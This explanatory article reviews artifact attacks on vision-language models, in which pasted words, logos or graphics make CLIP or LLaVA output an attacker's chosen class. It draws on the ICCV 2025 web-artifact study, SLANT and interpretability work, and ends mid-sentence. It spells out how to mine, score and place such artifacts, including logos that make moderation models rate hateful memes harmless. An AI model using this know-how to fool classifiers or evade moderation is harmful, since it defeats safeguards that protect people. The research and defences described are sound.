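# Combining adversarial visual artifacts to mislead image classifiers

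## What an artifact attack is

An artifact attack makes an image classifier mislabel a picture by adding a small visible item, such as a word, a logo or a symbol, without altering the picture's main subject. A person sees the same photo with something stuck on it, but the classifier outputs a class that the attacker chose beforehand. Much of the research on fooling classifiers instead concerns computed pixel changes that are too faint for people to notice.

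A model that sorts portraits into age groups correctly labels a photo of a young person. When someone pastes the misspelt word "senors" near the top edge, small enough to leave the face clear, the model changes its label to "senior". Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found that word by searching a large collection of web images for items that push models toward a given answer. Medical symbols and retirement-related imagery also pushed predictions toward "senior". Their paper, *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2025 and is the central study of such attacks.

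The attacks target vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images paired with text, mostly captioned pictures from the web. How a pasted word can affect such a model depends on how the model assigns a class to an image.

### How a model picks a class

An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark, has a thousand classes, from goldfish to traffic lights. The network turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers) and multiplies it by a set of learned weights for each class. This gives each class a score, and the network picks the class with the highest one. To add a class, someone has to collect labelled pictures and retrain the network.

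CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, works from written descriptions instead. It has two halves: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. Training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To sort portraits by age, a user writes one description per class, say "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of a senior", and CLIP compares the picture with each. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

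$$s(x, c) = \frac{u \cdot v_c}{\|u\|\,\|v_c\|}$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of the picture $x$, and $v_c$ is the embedding of the description of class $c$. The model predicts the class with the highest $s(x, c)$. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has seen no labelled examples for the task. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes the text as a way to generate the class weights on demand, whereas an ordinary classifier has fixed weights.

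Suppose, using invented numbers, that a portrait scores 0.25 for "young person" and 0.22 for "senior". Pasting a word onto it shifts the picture's embedding a little, and the scores become 0.24 and 0.27. The prediction changes to "senior", although the picture matches "young person" almost as well as before, because the attacker only needs to raise the "senior" score above the other. The model must also choose from a fixed list of descriptions. "A young person with a word written across the photo" would fit the picture better than either, but the model can't return it unless someone adds it to the list.

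LLaVA, another VLM in the ICCV 2025 study, classifies a picture by generating text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small trained layer converts them into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then writes a reply to a question such as "Which age group does this person belong to?", and the class named in the reply is the prediction. LLaVA doesn't compare the picture with a list of descriptions, though the question may contain the options. The wording of the question and the handling of vague replies could both affect the result, but Qraitem and colleagues give little detail on either.

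### The definition and the three types

Qraitem and colleagues define the attack with a pair of conditions. Write $f_\theta$ for the model, $x$ for the original picture, $a$ for the artifact and $x \oplus a$ for the picture with the artifact pasted on. The attack works if

$$\arg\max_{c} f_\theta(x) = \hat{c} \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_{c} f_\theta(x \oplus a) = c^{*}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the correct class and $c^{*}$ is the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The expression "arg max" simply means the class with the highest score.

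The two conditions exclude photos that the model already gets wrong and attacks that cause an error other than the target class. If the attacker wants "senior" and the model labels a child's photo "teen", the attack has failed. The formula would still admit cases that nobody would call an artifact attack, such as a large black square over the face that happens to produce the target class. So the definition also needs the informal requirement from the start of this section, that the artifact leave the main subject visible. In most of the experiments, the artifact is opaque and a tenth of the size of the image.

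The study sorts artifacts into three types with optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts written characters from an image. The simplest type is plain text, such as "senors" or "Retirement" for Senior, "katsu" for Japan, and "cRown" for Brown Hair. Graphics with text are logos and signs with lettering, such as a "Japan Cloud" logo for Japan. Graphics without text consist only of shapes and colours. For Japan, these were often red-and-white designs resembling the flag, and for Brown Hair, the search found brown logos and animal symbols.

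Qraitem and colleagues removed any text that spelled a class name exactly, because pasting the name of a wrong class onto an image is an older method, the typographic attack. In their conference slides, they describe the remaining words as scraped from graphics. That probably explains some strange spellings, such as "J^P^N" for Japan and "bofing" for Boeing, which look like OCR misreadings of stylised lettering. The search kept these spellings because they shifted the classifier's predictions.

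An artifact here is a separate, removable item laid on top of a finished picture. In other work on images, the word can mean a by-product of a process, such as the blocky patches left by heavy JPEG compression or the mangled fingers and garbled lettering in some AI-generated pictures. These by-products are spread through the image or are part of its content.

The same item can also mislead a model with no attacker involved. Many photos online carry a logo because a company put it there. If the logo changes the prediction, the model has the same weakness, but this counts as an attack only when someone adds the item to get the target class.

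### What the attacker needs

Attacks that compute faint pixel changes often rely on gradients, which measure how the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Calculating gradients directly requires the model's internal weights, but an artifact attack doesn't need those weights. The attacker must be able to send pictures to the model and see its outputs, and needs a collection of images to search for artifacts. The ICCV 2025 study used CC12M, a public set of about twelve million web images with captions. The attacker also needs a few pictures whose true class is known, to test candidate artifacts on; ten per class were enough in the study.

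The attacker needs to see only the label the model chooses for each picture, not its confidence, because the search ranks each artifact by the share of test pictures that the model assigns to the target class.

The attack requires little skill but many queries. CC12M yielded about 87,000 candidate artifacts. The age task has four classes, so ten pictures from each of the three non-target classes make thirty test pictures, and trying every candidate once on each picture takes about 2.6 million queries for a single target. That is a routine computation on a downloaded copy of CLIP, but it would be expensive and easy to notice through a paid service with rate limits. An attacker facing such a service would do better to search on a public model and hope that the artifacts also work on the private one, as they often do.

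### From handwritten labels to mined logos

According to the contribution notes of Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read and proposed attacks with written words, which Chelsea Voss then tested. The team put wrong handwritten labels on household items and found that the labels often changed the classification. They also automated the attack by overlaying a word eight times on a photo. CLIP classified a picture of a meerkat overlaid with "iPod" as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. OpenAI's March 2021 announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, introduced the name "typographic attacks" and noted that they require only pen and paper.

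Some of those first attacks already used words other than the class name. In 2021, Goh and colleagues looked for individual units in the network that responded both to an object and to some piece of text, then pasted that text onto images. They used "trash" for the class waste container (which worked on 95.4% of test images), "meow" for Siamese cat and a row of dollar signs for piggy bank. Qraitem and colleagues write in the abstract of their ICCV 2025 study that the typographic attack had dealt only with text that matches the target class exactly, which is too strong as a description of all earlier work. The 2021 work did not, however, include an automatic search through web images or test logos.

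Researchers who were not studying attacks found the same weakness. In 2023 Zhiheng Li and co-workers reported that models associated Chinese-character watermarks with the ImageNet class "carton". *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the effect appeared in models ranging from ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, to CLIP. This is a spurious correlation, a learned link between a class and a cue that does not make an image a member of that class. ResNet-50 has no text encoder and was not trained on captions, so the problem is not limited to models that have been. Kirill Bykov and co-workers extended the finding to text in Arabic, Latin and Hindi and to other ImageNet classes. In both studies, people had to know what sort of cue to look for.

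*SLANT* used a search instead of that prior knowledge. Qraitem and colleagues collected about 87,000 logo images from CC12M, pasted each one into the top left corner of test pictures, and ranked the logos by how often the model then predicted a chosen class. An Adidas logo on a photo of a person made the model more likely to predict "greedy", and several logos with no visible connection to harmlessness made content-moderation models classify hateful memes as harmless. The logos they found for ImageNet included a migrant-education logo whose colours led CLIP to classify a parking meter as a traffic light.

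The same four researchers then wrote the ICCV 2025 study, which covers plain text as well as logos. It separates graphics with lettering from those without, chooses the best position for each artifact, and tests the effect of placing several artifacts in the same image.

### Hard cases

The study describes its artifacts as text that does not match the class and as cues that are only spuriously linked to it. Both descriptions clearly fit many of the artifacts. For example, a Wi-Fi icon turned up as an artifact for Airbus, and the badge of the Portland Trail Blazers, a basketball team, turned up as one for Boeing, though neither has anything to do with its class. It is less clear that the descriptions fit other examples.

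| Artifact | Target class | Relation to the class name | Possible evidence in an unaltered photo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "senors" | Senior | Misspelling, two letters off | Hardly |
| "KID" | Child | Synonym | Weak, for instance on clothing |
| "Japan Cloud" logo | Japan | Contains the full name | Yes, on a shopfront or sign |
| Airbus logo | Airbus | Emblem of the company, no text | Yes, on the aircraft |

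"Senors" passes a filter that looks for exact class names, but most English readers would take it for a typing error, so it is close to a misspelled typographic attack. Qraitem and colleagues call the oldest age group "Elderly" when they list the classes and "Senior" when they show the artifacts. If the model compared portraits with the word "elderly", an exact-match filter would have let even a correctly spelled "senior" through. "KID" and "Youth" match their classes, Child and Teen, in meaning but not in spelling. "Smile!" differs from Smiling by little more than its ending.

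The "Japan Cloud" logo contains the exact name of the target class, "Japan". Either the filter compared whole strings, so "Japan Cloud" did not match "Japan", or it did not apply to text inside graphics. Using this logo is in effect a typographic attack.

All four cues are spurious under the definition above. Writing "KID" on a portrait of an adult does not make the adult a child, and pasting an Airbus emblem over the sky does not change who built the aeroplane below it. But a model that learns to use such cues is not always making a mistake. The Japan example comes from a task in which the model has to say which country a photo is from, and a person would sensibly look at the street signs. A manufacturer's emblem on a fuselage is likewise decent evidence of the manufacturer. The model fails to distinguish a sign that belongs to the scene from one that somebody laid on top of it, which is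 a narrower failing than associating Wi-Fi icons with Airbus.

*SLANT* partly addressed this problem by excluding logos with a genuine link to the class. A logo that depicts a traffic light, for example, will naturally raise the prediction "traffic light". One of the researchers reviewed the fifty top-ranked logos for each class and removed such cases, which took under two minutes per task. The ICCV 2025 study describes no corresponding step. The rule might not have removed the Airbus logo, which shows no aircraft but identifies the class about as directly as the written name would.

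The attacks still succeed in these hard cases, since the altered photo shows a young person or a Boeing and the model gives the wrong answer. But the hard cases make it less certain that the attacks go beyond class-matching text. The study reports success by type of artifact, not by how close each artifact is to the class name. Its figures for "non-matching" text therefore combine "senors" with "Service", and its figures for graphics with text include logos that spell out the class. Graphics without text provide the clearest evidence of a wider weakness, but they were also the least effective of the three types when used alone.

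## Why pasted text and logos change a prediction

The usual explanation for these attacks begins with the training data. Many web captions repeat words visible in the picture, and companies repeatedly put the same logos beside the same products and places. Training rewards a model for using any cue that helps match a picture with its caption, so the model learns to use both text and logos. When someone pastes such a cue onto an unrelated photo, the photo's embedding moves towards the descriptions that the cue usually accompanied. Qraitem and colleagues give this account in the ICCV 2025 study, but most of the measurements supporting it come from other researchers, and nearly all the measurements concern text.

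### Captions that repeat the picture

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran OCR on the nearly two billion images in LAION-2B, then the most popular public collection of captioned web images, and compared the results with the captions. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and in about 61% of those the caption repeated at least one visible word exactly. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches to allow for OCR errors.

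LAION-2B's builders dropped every image-caption pair to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity below 0.28. CLIP favours pairs whose caption repeats the text visible in the image, so this filter probably made such repetition more common. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined CC12M, whose builders filtered with fixed rules instead of CLIP. In CC12M, 37% of images contained text, and 6% of caption words matched the visible text exactly (17% with near matches), so web captions repeat visible words even without CLIP's selection. The study gives no such figures for WIT-400M, the collection used to train the original CLIP.

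To find out how much CLIP relies on words that appear in both an image and its caption, the researchers painted over text in LAION images and measured the similarity between picture and caption again. For images with text, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297 when they removed all the text, and to 0.299 when they removed only the words shared with the caption. Painting over areas copied from the text layout of other images lowered it only to 0.326. Some pictures scored higher without their text, so visible words can also reduce similarity when the caption describes something else.

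### What training rewards

During training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions and has to match them up. For picture $x_i$ with caption $t_i$, the error to be reduced is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(x_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s(x_i, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity from before and $\tau$ is a number that controls how heavily close competitors count. The error is small when the picture's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch. CLIP adds a matching term for finding the right picture for each caption.

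This formula doesn't distinguish between recognising an object and reading a label. Suppose one of the 4,096 pairs in a batch is a book cover showing a castle, with a caption that repeats the book's title. The other captions probably don't contain that title, so the model can find the right match by reading it, without recognising the castle or even that the object is a book.

Lin and colleagues tested this by training new models on selected parts of LAION-2B. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, each trained on three million image-text pairs.

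| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% |
| Images with text, no word shared with the caption | 19.3% |
| Images with text, every caption word in the image | 1.2% |

Text in the images did little harm by itself, but accuracy fell sharply when the captions repeated it, presumably because the model could match images to captions using the text alone. Models trained only on images with text were also better at matching a word drawn on a blank background with the same word typed. This ability didn't keep improving as captions repeated more of the text, which the researchers attributed to shorter captions in those subsets.

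They also trained a larger model on about 100 million LAION pairs with no detected text. The average similarity between a drawn word and the same word typed was 0.163 for this model, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B. The new model still reached 52.6% on ImageNet. Its lower similarity is good evidence that sensitivity to text comes from the training pairs, though similarity to a drawn word is only an indirect measure of vulnerability to attack.

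Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that models gradually learn to recognise the general content of images from early in training, but the ability to read text appears abruptly after many training steps.

### How a word reaches the embedding

CLIP's image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. It also uses one extra vector, the class token, that doesn't represent any patch. In every layer, units called attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, and each head gives some patches more weight than others. After the last layer, the class token becomes the picture's embedding. A word pasted in small type covers only a few patches, so it can dominate the embedding only if some heads give those patches weight far out of proportion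 to their area.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched for such heads. They pasted the names of wrong classes onto pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At each layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the pasted word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across layers, while accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, jumped in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model.

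To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text along the bottom of 10,000 photos that originally contained very little. They gave each head $h$ a Typographic Attention Score:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$ when it updates the class token. The fraction is the share of the head's patch attention that falls on the text. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the network, and word accuracy jumped only after them.

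A head might give text a lot of weight without affecting the prediction, so Hufe and colleagues tested heads by switching them off. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept the change if accuracy on the attacked pictures improved. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or after several heads in a row brought no improvement. The procedure requires no retraining.

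| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with a wrong name pasted on | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% |

Accuracy also rose by 12 to 17 points on 1,000 attacks handwritten on sticky notes. The largest loss on ordinary pictures was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on aircraft types. In a separate test, the researchers left the heads switched on but shifted their attention from the patches to the class token. The more they shifted it, the less the pasted word affected the prediction. Together, these results are strong evidence that a small group of heads is responsible for much of the effect of pasted words.

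The eight heads account for most, but not all, of the effect. In ViT-B, pasting a wrong name on the image lowered accuracy by 27.4 points, and switching off these heads restored 19.9 of them. The rest of the drop may come from other heads that process the text, or from the words covering part of the object.

Switching off heads as a defence makes the model much worse at reading. On a benchmark of word images, accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the list of possible words. Blurring any text that an OCR program finds worked better on the attacked ImageNet-100 pictures for all five models, though the program has to run on every picture. With ViT-G, blurring gave 79.6% accuracy, against 68.8% for switching off heads. Switching off heads can still be useful when the model doesn't need to read. On one melanoma dataset, pasted text lowered a skin-lesion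 model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads brought it back to 81.4%.

The protection may be weaker in models such as LLaVA, because they pass the patch vectors to the language model, with or without the class token. These tests also used only written words as attacks, so it remains unknown whether the same heads carry the effect of a logo.

### Spelling or meaning

"Senors" and "Retirement" both push portraits towards "senior", but "Senors" is spelled like the class name, while "Retirement" is related to it in meaning. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) tried to separate these two influences. They built a set of word pairs, some with similar meanings but different spellings, such as "sofa" and "couch", and others with similar spellings but different meanings, such as "desert" and "dessert". They then compared how well each layer distinguished the words by appearance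 and by meaning.

Through most of the network, words behaved like visual textures. Later layers separated words by meaning better than earlier ones, but mainly because they better distinguished spellings. A clear separation by meaning appeared only in the final block. Wang and Ma report that fine-tuning this last part makes a model more robust to typographic attacks.

This goes against the common view that a model builds up the meaning of a pasted word gradually, layer by layer. It is consistent with the *Dyslexify* results, since a classifier can tell a hundred pasted words apart by their spelling alone. Meaning can still matter to the attack, because the prediction depends on the embedding that leaves the final block. Words related to the target class do work, as in the 2021 experiments by Goh and colleagues, where pasting "trash" made the model classify most test images as waste containers.

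Some of the meaning may also come from the text encoder. The image encoder may have learned to place a drawn "trash" near the typed word "trash", and the text encoder may place "trash" near "waste container". The picture would then end up close to the wrong description even if the image encoder has only learned what the letters look like. This could also explain why the search found both misspellings and synonyms.

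### Other unexpected cues

The studies of text all began with a feature already suspected of misleading the classifier. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead searched CLIP's final layer for anything that contributed more to a prediction than it should. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each class token as a combination of a few components from a stock of 30,000. Many of these components respond to one recognisable thing, and some of those things, such as clip art, game graphics and maps of US states, had little to do with the ImageNet categories.

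For each component $j$, the researchers estimated how much the similarity $s$ between picture and description would drop if the component were absent:

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the component's strength in that picture. They first recorded the usual contributions for genuine members of a class. Then they took pictures from outside the class that nevertheless scored highly for it, and flagged components whose contribution was far above the usual range. After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they counted over 220 failure cases of four kinds: ambiguous words (a "crane" is a bird or a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, and spurious visual correlations.

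The search therefore found text without being designed to, which supports the account above. The comparison with ordinary classifiers fits that account less well. Dreyer and colleagues trained such classifiers on the same image embeddings and found that they were more reliable than matching images to written descriptions when images contained text, but less reliable when there were spurious visual correlations. Matching images to descriptions thus seems to make the text problem worse without being the main source of the visual one.

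A colour alone can cause the visual kind of error. In a melanoma classifier trained on CLIP-style embeddings, one influential component responded to a red hue in the background. Adding red to the pictures cut accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%, because the classifier associated red with harmless lesions. However, that classifier learned from a medical dataset, so the result isn't evidence that models learn such links from web captions.

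### Logos and graphics without text

The best evidence linking the effects of text and logos comes from a study of models that write answers. In *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models on logos without lettering. The models reported text, typically the brand name, for 53% to 66% of the logos, and continued to make this error even when instructed to extract only visible text. In LLaVA, a small layer converts image vectors into the language model's input. Setting 32 of that layer's output dimensions to zero reduced the error by 29.6 points and lowered accuracy on logos with real text by only 3.2 points. Zeroing 32 random dimensions changed almost nothing.

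A wordless emblem can therefore act on LLaVA much like a written name, which would explain why an Airbus emblem works as an artifact for Airbus. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that aligned logos with their names, but they infer that link from the model's behaviour and didn't measure it in the data. That link also doesn't explain why a logo should push a model towards something other than the logo's brand.

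The traffic-light and harmlessness logos from *SLANT* are examples of that. So is the Apple logo, which the same search repeatedly returned for the class "iPod". It very likely appears beside iPods online. Qraitem and colleagues also pasted on randomly chosen logos, which had little effect, so the model responds to particular logos rather than to any logo. Logos they found using LLaVA's image encoder, a CLIP model, worked on LLaVA too. These controls show that the effect is real and begins in the image encoder, but they don't show where the encoder learned it.

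In the ICCV 2025 study, the evidence that graphics without text work because of the training data consists of examples, such as the red-and-white, flag-like designs for Japan. But a model that had learned only what the Japanese flag looks like could make the same mistake without having seen the logo near the word "Japan". A search over so many candidates may also find a graphic whose embedding is close to that of the target description for no reason that a person would recognise.

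Counting would help to decide between these explanations. For an artifact $a$ and a class $c$, someone could search a public training set for images that contain the artifact and calculate

$$\text{lift}(a, c) = \frac{P(c \text{ in the caption} \mid a \text{ in the image})}{P(c \text{ in the caption})}$$

A lift of 1 means that the class name is as common beside the artifact as elsewhere. If co-occurrence in the training data explains why artifacts work, those with a higher lift should change more predictions. This should hold among weak artifacts as well as the most effective ones the search found. Testing this requires a model with public training data, such as OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B.

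Newly drawn red-and-white designs would be a second check, since they can't have appeared beside "Japan" in any caption. If they work as well as the logos from the web, resemblance to the flag is enough. The most direct test would be to remove the pairs in which a graphic and a class occur together, retrain the model and see whether the graphic still works, much as Lin and colleagues did for text.

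## How effective artifacts are found

An attacker can find effective graphics by trying many and keeping the ones that change the classifier's prediction, without knowing why they work. In the ICCV 2025 study, Qraitem and colleagues collected candidates from web images, scored each one on a small set of test pictures, and searched for the best position for the highest-scoring ones.

### Collecting candidates

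Most images in CC12M are ordinary photos, so the researchers first had to separate out the graphics. They used CLIP to compare the images with broad prompts such as "a photo of a graphic" and kept the 1% that matched best. This simple filter finds many logos because companies put so many online as separate image files. An attacker can paste such a file onto another picture without having to cut the logo out first.

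To check the filter, the researchers looked through 1,000 of the selected images and judged fewer than 2% to be irrelevant. A few irrelevant images do little harm, because each just adds a candidate that uses some test runs and gets a low score if it has no effect. Missed graphics are a bigger limitation, and checking the selected images can't reveal them. The filter will tend to miss a badge on a jacket or a symbol on a shop window, because the rest of the image is an ordinary photo.

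After the researchers had sorted this material by type with OCR and removed exact class names, about 87,000 artifacts remained.

The study reports only the total number of candidates across all three artifact types, which makes the types harder to compare. A search through 50,000 candidates will usually find a stronger best artifact than a search through 5,000, even if the two collections are equally good on average. Text artifacts were the most effective type in the study, but a larger pool of candidates could account for part of that lead.

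### Scoring and placement

To score an artifact for a target class, the researchers pasted it onto opposing-class images, meaning pictures whose true class is something else. For the target "senior", these are portraits of children, teenagers and younger adults. The impact score is the share of these pictures that the model assigns to the target class once the artifact is in place:

$$P_{c^*}(a) = \frac{|\{x \in D : f_\theta(x \oplus a) = c^*\}|}{|D|}$$

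Here $D$ is the set of opposing-class images, vertical bars denote the size of a set, and $f_\theta$ is now the model's predicted class. For example, an artifact that makes the model label 21 of 30 portraits "senior" has an impact score of 0.7.

This measure is rough because it includes portraits that the model would have labelled "senior" without any artifact, and portraits on which the artifact happened to cover something important. Qraitem and colleagues used it only for ranking. Their final success rates also depend on a masking check, which tests whether the model still classifies the picture correctly when a blank patch covers the artifact's area.

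During scoring, the researchers pasted artifacts at random positions. They then took the top scorers of each type, tried them at a set of candidate positions and kept the position with the highest success rate. With $|A|$ artifacts, $|D|$ pictures and $|L|$ positions, testing every artifact on every picture at every position takes $|A| \times |D| \times |L|$ model evaluations, while the scoring stage takes only $|A| \times |D|$. Random placement also favours artifacts that work at almost any position.

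However, the search can overlook an artifact that works well only in certain positions. Suppose there are nine possible positions, and a logo works on 90% of pictures in the top middle but on only 20% in each of the other eight. Its average is 28%, so it will probably rank below a word that works on 50% of pictures in every position, and it may never reach the placement stage. *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top middle was the most effective position for all three types of artifact. Someone repeating the search could therefore score every artifact there from the start, without extra computation.

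### What a search costs

The smallest tasks in the study have two classes, such as smiling and frowning. With ten opposing-class images, scoring 87,000 artifacts for one target takes 870,000 model evaluations. Testing each artifact at nine positions would take 7.8 million. If the attacker instead keeps the top 50 of each type and tests only those 150 at nine positions, the placement stage adds just 13,500 evaluations. (The nine positions and the top 50 are illustrative numbers.)

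The number of evaluations rises with the number of classes, because the study used ten pictures per class. One of its datasets, Country211, has photos from 211 countries. If a search for artifacts that push photos towards "Japan" included every other country, it would use 2,100 opposing-class images and need about 183 million evaluations.

An attacker with several targets can reuse most of this work across them. Each time the attacker pastes an artifact onto a picture, the model makes one prediction, which counts towards the artifact's score for the predicted class. In the age task, testing 87,000 artifacts on 40 pictures takes about 3.5 million evaluations and scores every artifact for all four targets. Four separate searches would take 10.4 million. For Country211, one shared run of about 184 million evaluations would cover all 211 targets, compared with more than 38 billion for separate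 searches.

### Are ten pictures per class enough?

Qraitem and colleagues tested this by varying the number of pictures they used to estimate the artifacts' effects. For every type of artifact, the attacks' success rate, averaged over all models and datasets, levelled off quickly as the number of pictures grew. They concluded that a small sample gives a reliable estimate of an artifact's effect.

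The experiment supports a weaker claim. An average over many artifacts can be accurate even when the individual scores are far off, because the errors partly cancel. Take an artifact that fools the model on exactly half of all opposing-class images, and suppose the result on each picture is independent. On ten pictures, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

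or 16 percentage points. The score will fall between 20% and 80% about 98% of the time, so ten pictures can't reliably distinguish this artifact from one with a true rate of 70%.

Choosing the highest scorers adds a selection problem, because artifacts with lucky scores are more likely to make the list. The chance that an artifact with a true rate of 50% succeeds on at least nine of ten pictures is

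$$\frac{\binom{10}{9} + \binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

Among 1,000 mediocre artifacts, about 11 will succeed on at least nine pictures by luck. If the collection also contains five excellent artifacts with a true success rate of 90%, about four of them will do the same, since each has a 74% chance. The attacker ends up with about 15 artifacts that look excellent, 11 of which are mediocre. On new pictures, these 15 will succeed only about 60% of the time.

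Poor artifacts are much less likely to pass by luck. One with a true success rate of 20% has about a four-in-a-million chance of succeeding on nine or more of ten pictures. Even if all 87,000 candidates were that weak, the expected number to pass would be less than one. Testing on ten pictures therefore eliminates nearly all the poor artifacts, which may be why the average success rate levelled off so early.

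The problem also shrinks quickly as the number of classes grows. The age task has thirty opposing-class images, and among 1,000 artifacts with a true success rate of 50%, the expected number that succeed on 27 of those images is 0.004. The problem therefore applies mainly to the two-class tasks, gender and smiling.

These calculations assume that all pictures are equally easy to flip. But the classifier is nearly undecided about some portraits, and almost any artifact may flip those. If several of the ten search pictures are like that, many artifacts will get inflated scores.

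Luck may explain some of the stranger artifacts that the search found, such as "VODKA" for Woman, "SHAPE" for Smiling and "BURG" for Frowning, all from two-class tasks. The model may have learned real associations with these words, or they may have done well on ten pictures by chance. Qraitem and colleagues show them as examples without individual success rates, so a reader can't tell which. "K-POP" for South Korea is easier to accept as a real association, because the connection is obvious and the country task has many more classes.

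The placement stage can inflate scores further by chance if it reuses the same pictures. For an artifact with a true success rate of 50% in every position, the best of nine independent scores, one per position, would average 73% on ten pictures. The real inflation would probably be smaller, since scores for the same artifact on the same pictures tend to rise and fall together.

Qraitem and colleagues measured their final success rates on pictures they hadn't used in the search. This removes the inflation from the reported rates, because a mediocre artifact that got a lucky score in the search will go back to succeeding about half the time. But it can't recover an excellent artifact that did badly on the search pictures and wasn't selected, so the reported rates may understate what the same 87,000 candidates could achieve.

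The attacker could reduce the problem by retesting the top 200 artifacts on 100 new pictures. This would take 20,000 evaluations, compared with 870,000 for the first round. An artifact with a true success rate of 50% would almost never succeed on 80 or more of the new pictures, while one with a true rate of 90% nearly always would. The attacker would then need another set of pictures to measure the winners' success rate fairly.

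### SLANT, the earlier search for logos

Much of this method comes from *SLANT*, the 2024 study of logos. Qraitem and colleagues built its logo collection by comparing each CC12M image $x$ with a set $P$ of prompts describing logos and adding up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \in P} \text{CLIPScore}(x, p)$$

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. The researchers kept the images with the top 1% of totals and estimated from a sample of 200 that 2% of them were not logos. The sample was so small that the true share could plausibly be from 0.6% to 5%, so the later check of 1,000 images is much more precise.

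They then ranked the logos by essentially the same impact score as the later study. The main difference is that they always placed the logo in the top left corner, which treats all logos alike but can miss those that work better elsewhere.

For ImageNet, the researchers mined logos for four targets: traffic light, parachute, iPod and starfish. They pasted one to four logos into the corners of test pictures and measured how well a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B performed. As they added logos, the model's overall accuracy fell substantially, and its precision on the target class fell further, in some cases almost to zero.

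Precision is the share of pictures labelled "traffic light" that really show one. In a task with a thousand classes, an attack can push precision close to zero while failing on most pictures. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each class, so 49,950 of its 50,000 pictures don't show a traffic light. If logos make the model label 1% of those as traffic lights, there are about 500 false positives against at most 50 correct labels, and precision falls to about 9%. If they fool it on 10%, precision falls to about 1%.

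The study's results for people are easier to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4 for about a dozen pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "innocent" and "criminal", and had CLIP choose between the adjectives in each pair for portraits from two collections, FairFace and UTKFace. They averaged CLIP's scores over eleven phrasings, including "a photo of a greedy person", to reduce the influence of any one wording. In one set of results, a single logo raised the prediction rate for "greedy" by 40% and the rate for "cruel" by almost 60%, to nearly 100%. CLIP must therefore have labelled many people "cruel" even without a logo, which is unsurprising because it had only two options. With more logos, the average rate for the negative adjectives approached 100% in two versions of CLIP.

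Logos mined on LLaVA's image encoder also made LLaVA give negative answers more often when the researchers asked it directly whether a person was, for example, "(1) Greedy or (2) Generous".

Qraitem and colleagues note that these associations may not last. The web changes as companies run new campaigns and public opinion shifts, so a model trained on newer data may associate the same logo with something else. An attacker may then have to repeat the search when the target model changes.

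### Searching with access to the model

An attacker who can look inside the model doesn't have to try every candidate. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced a method that uses this access, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), designed to help people find weaknesses in a classifier. It looks for copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one natural image into another causes a chosen misclassification. For example, pasting a picture of a cat onto a photo of an envelope can make the model label the photo "carton".

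Casper and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. For each pair of classes, such as envelope and carton, it works as follows:

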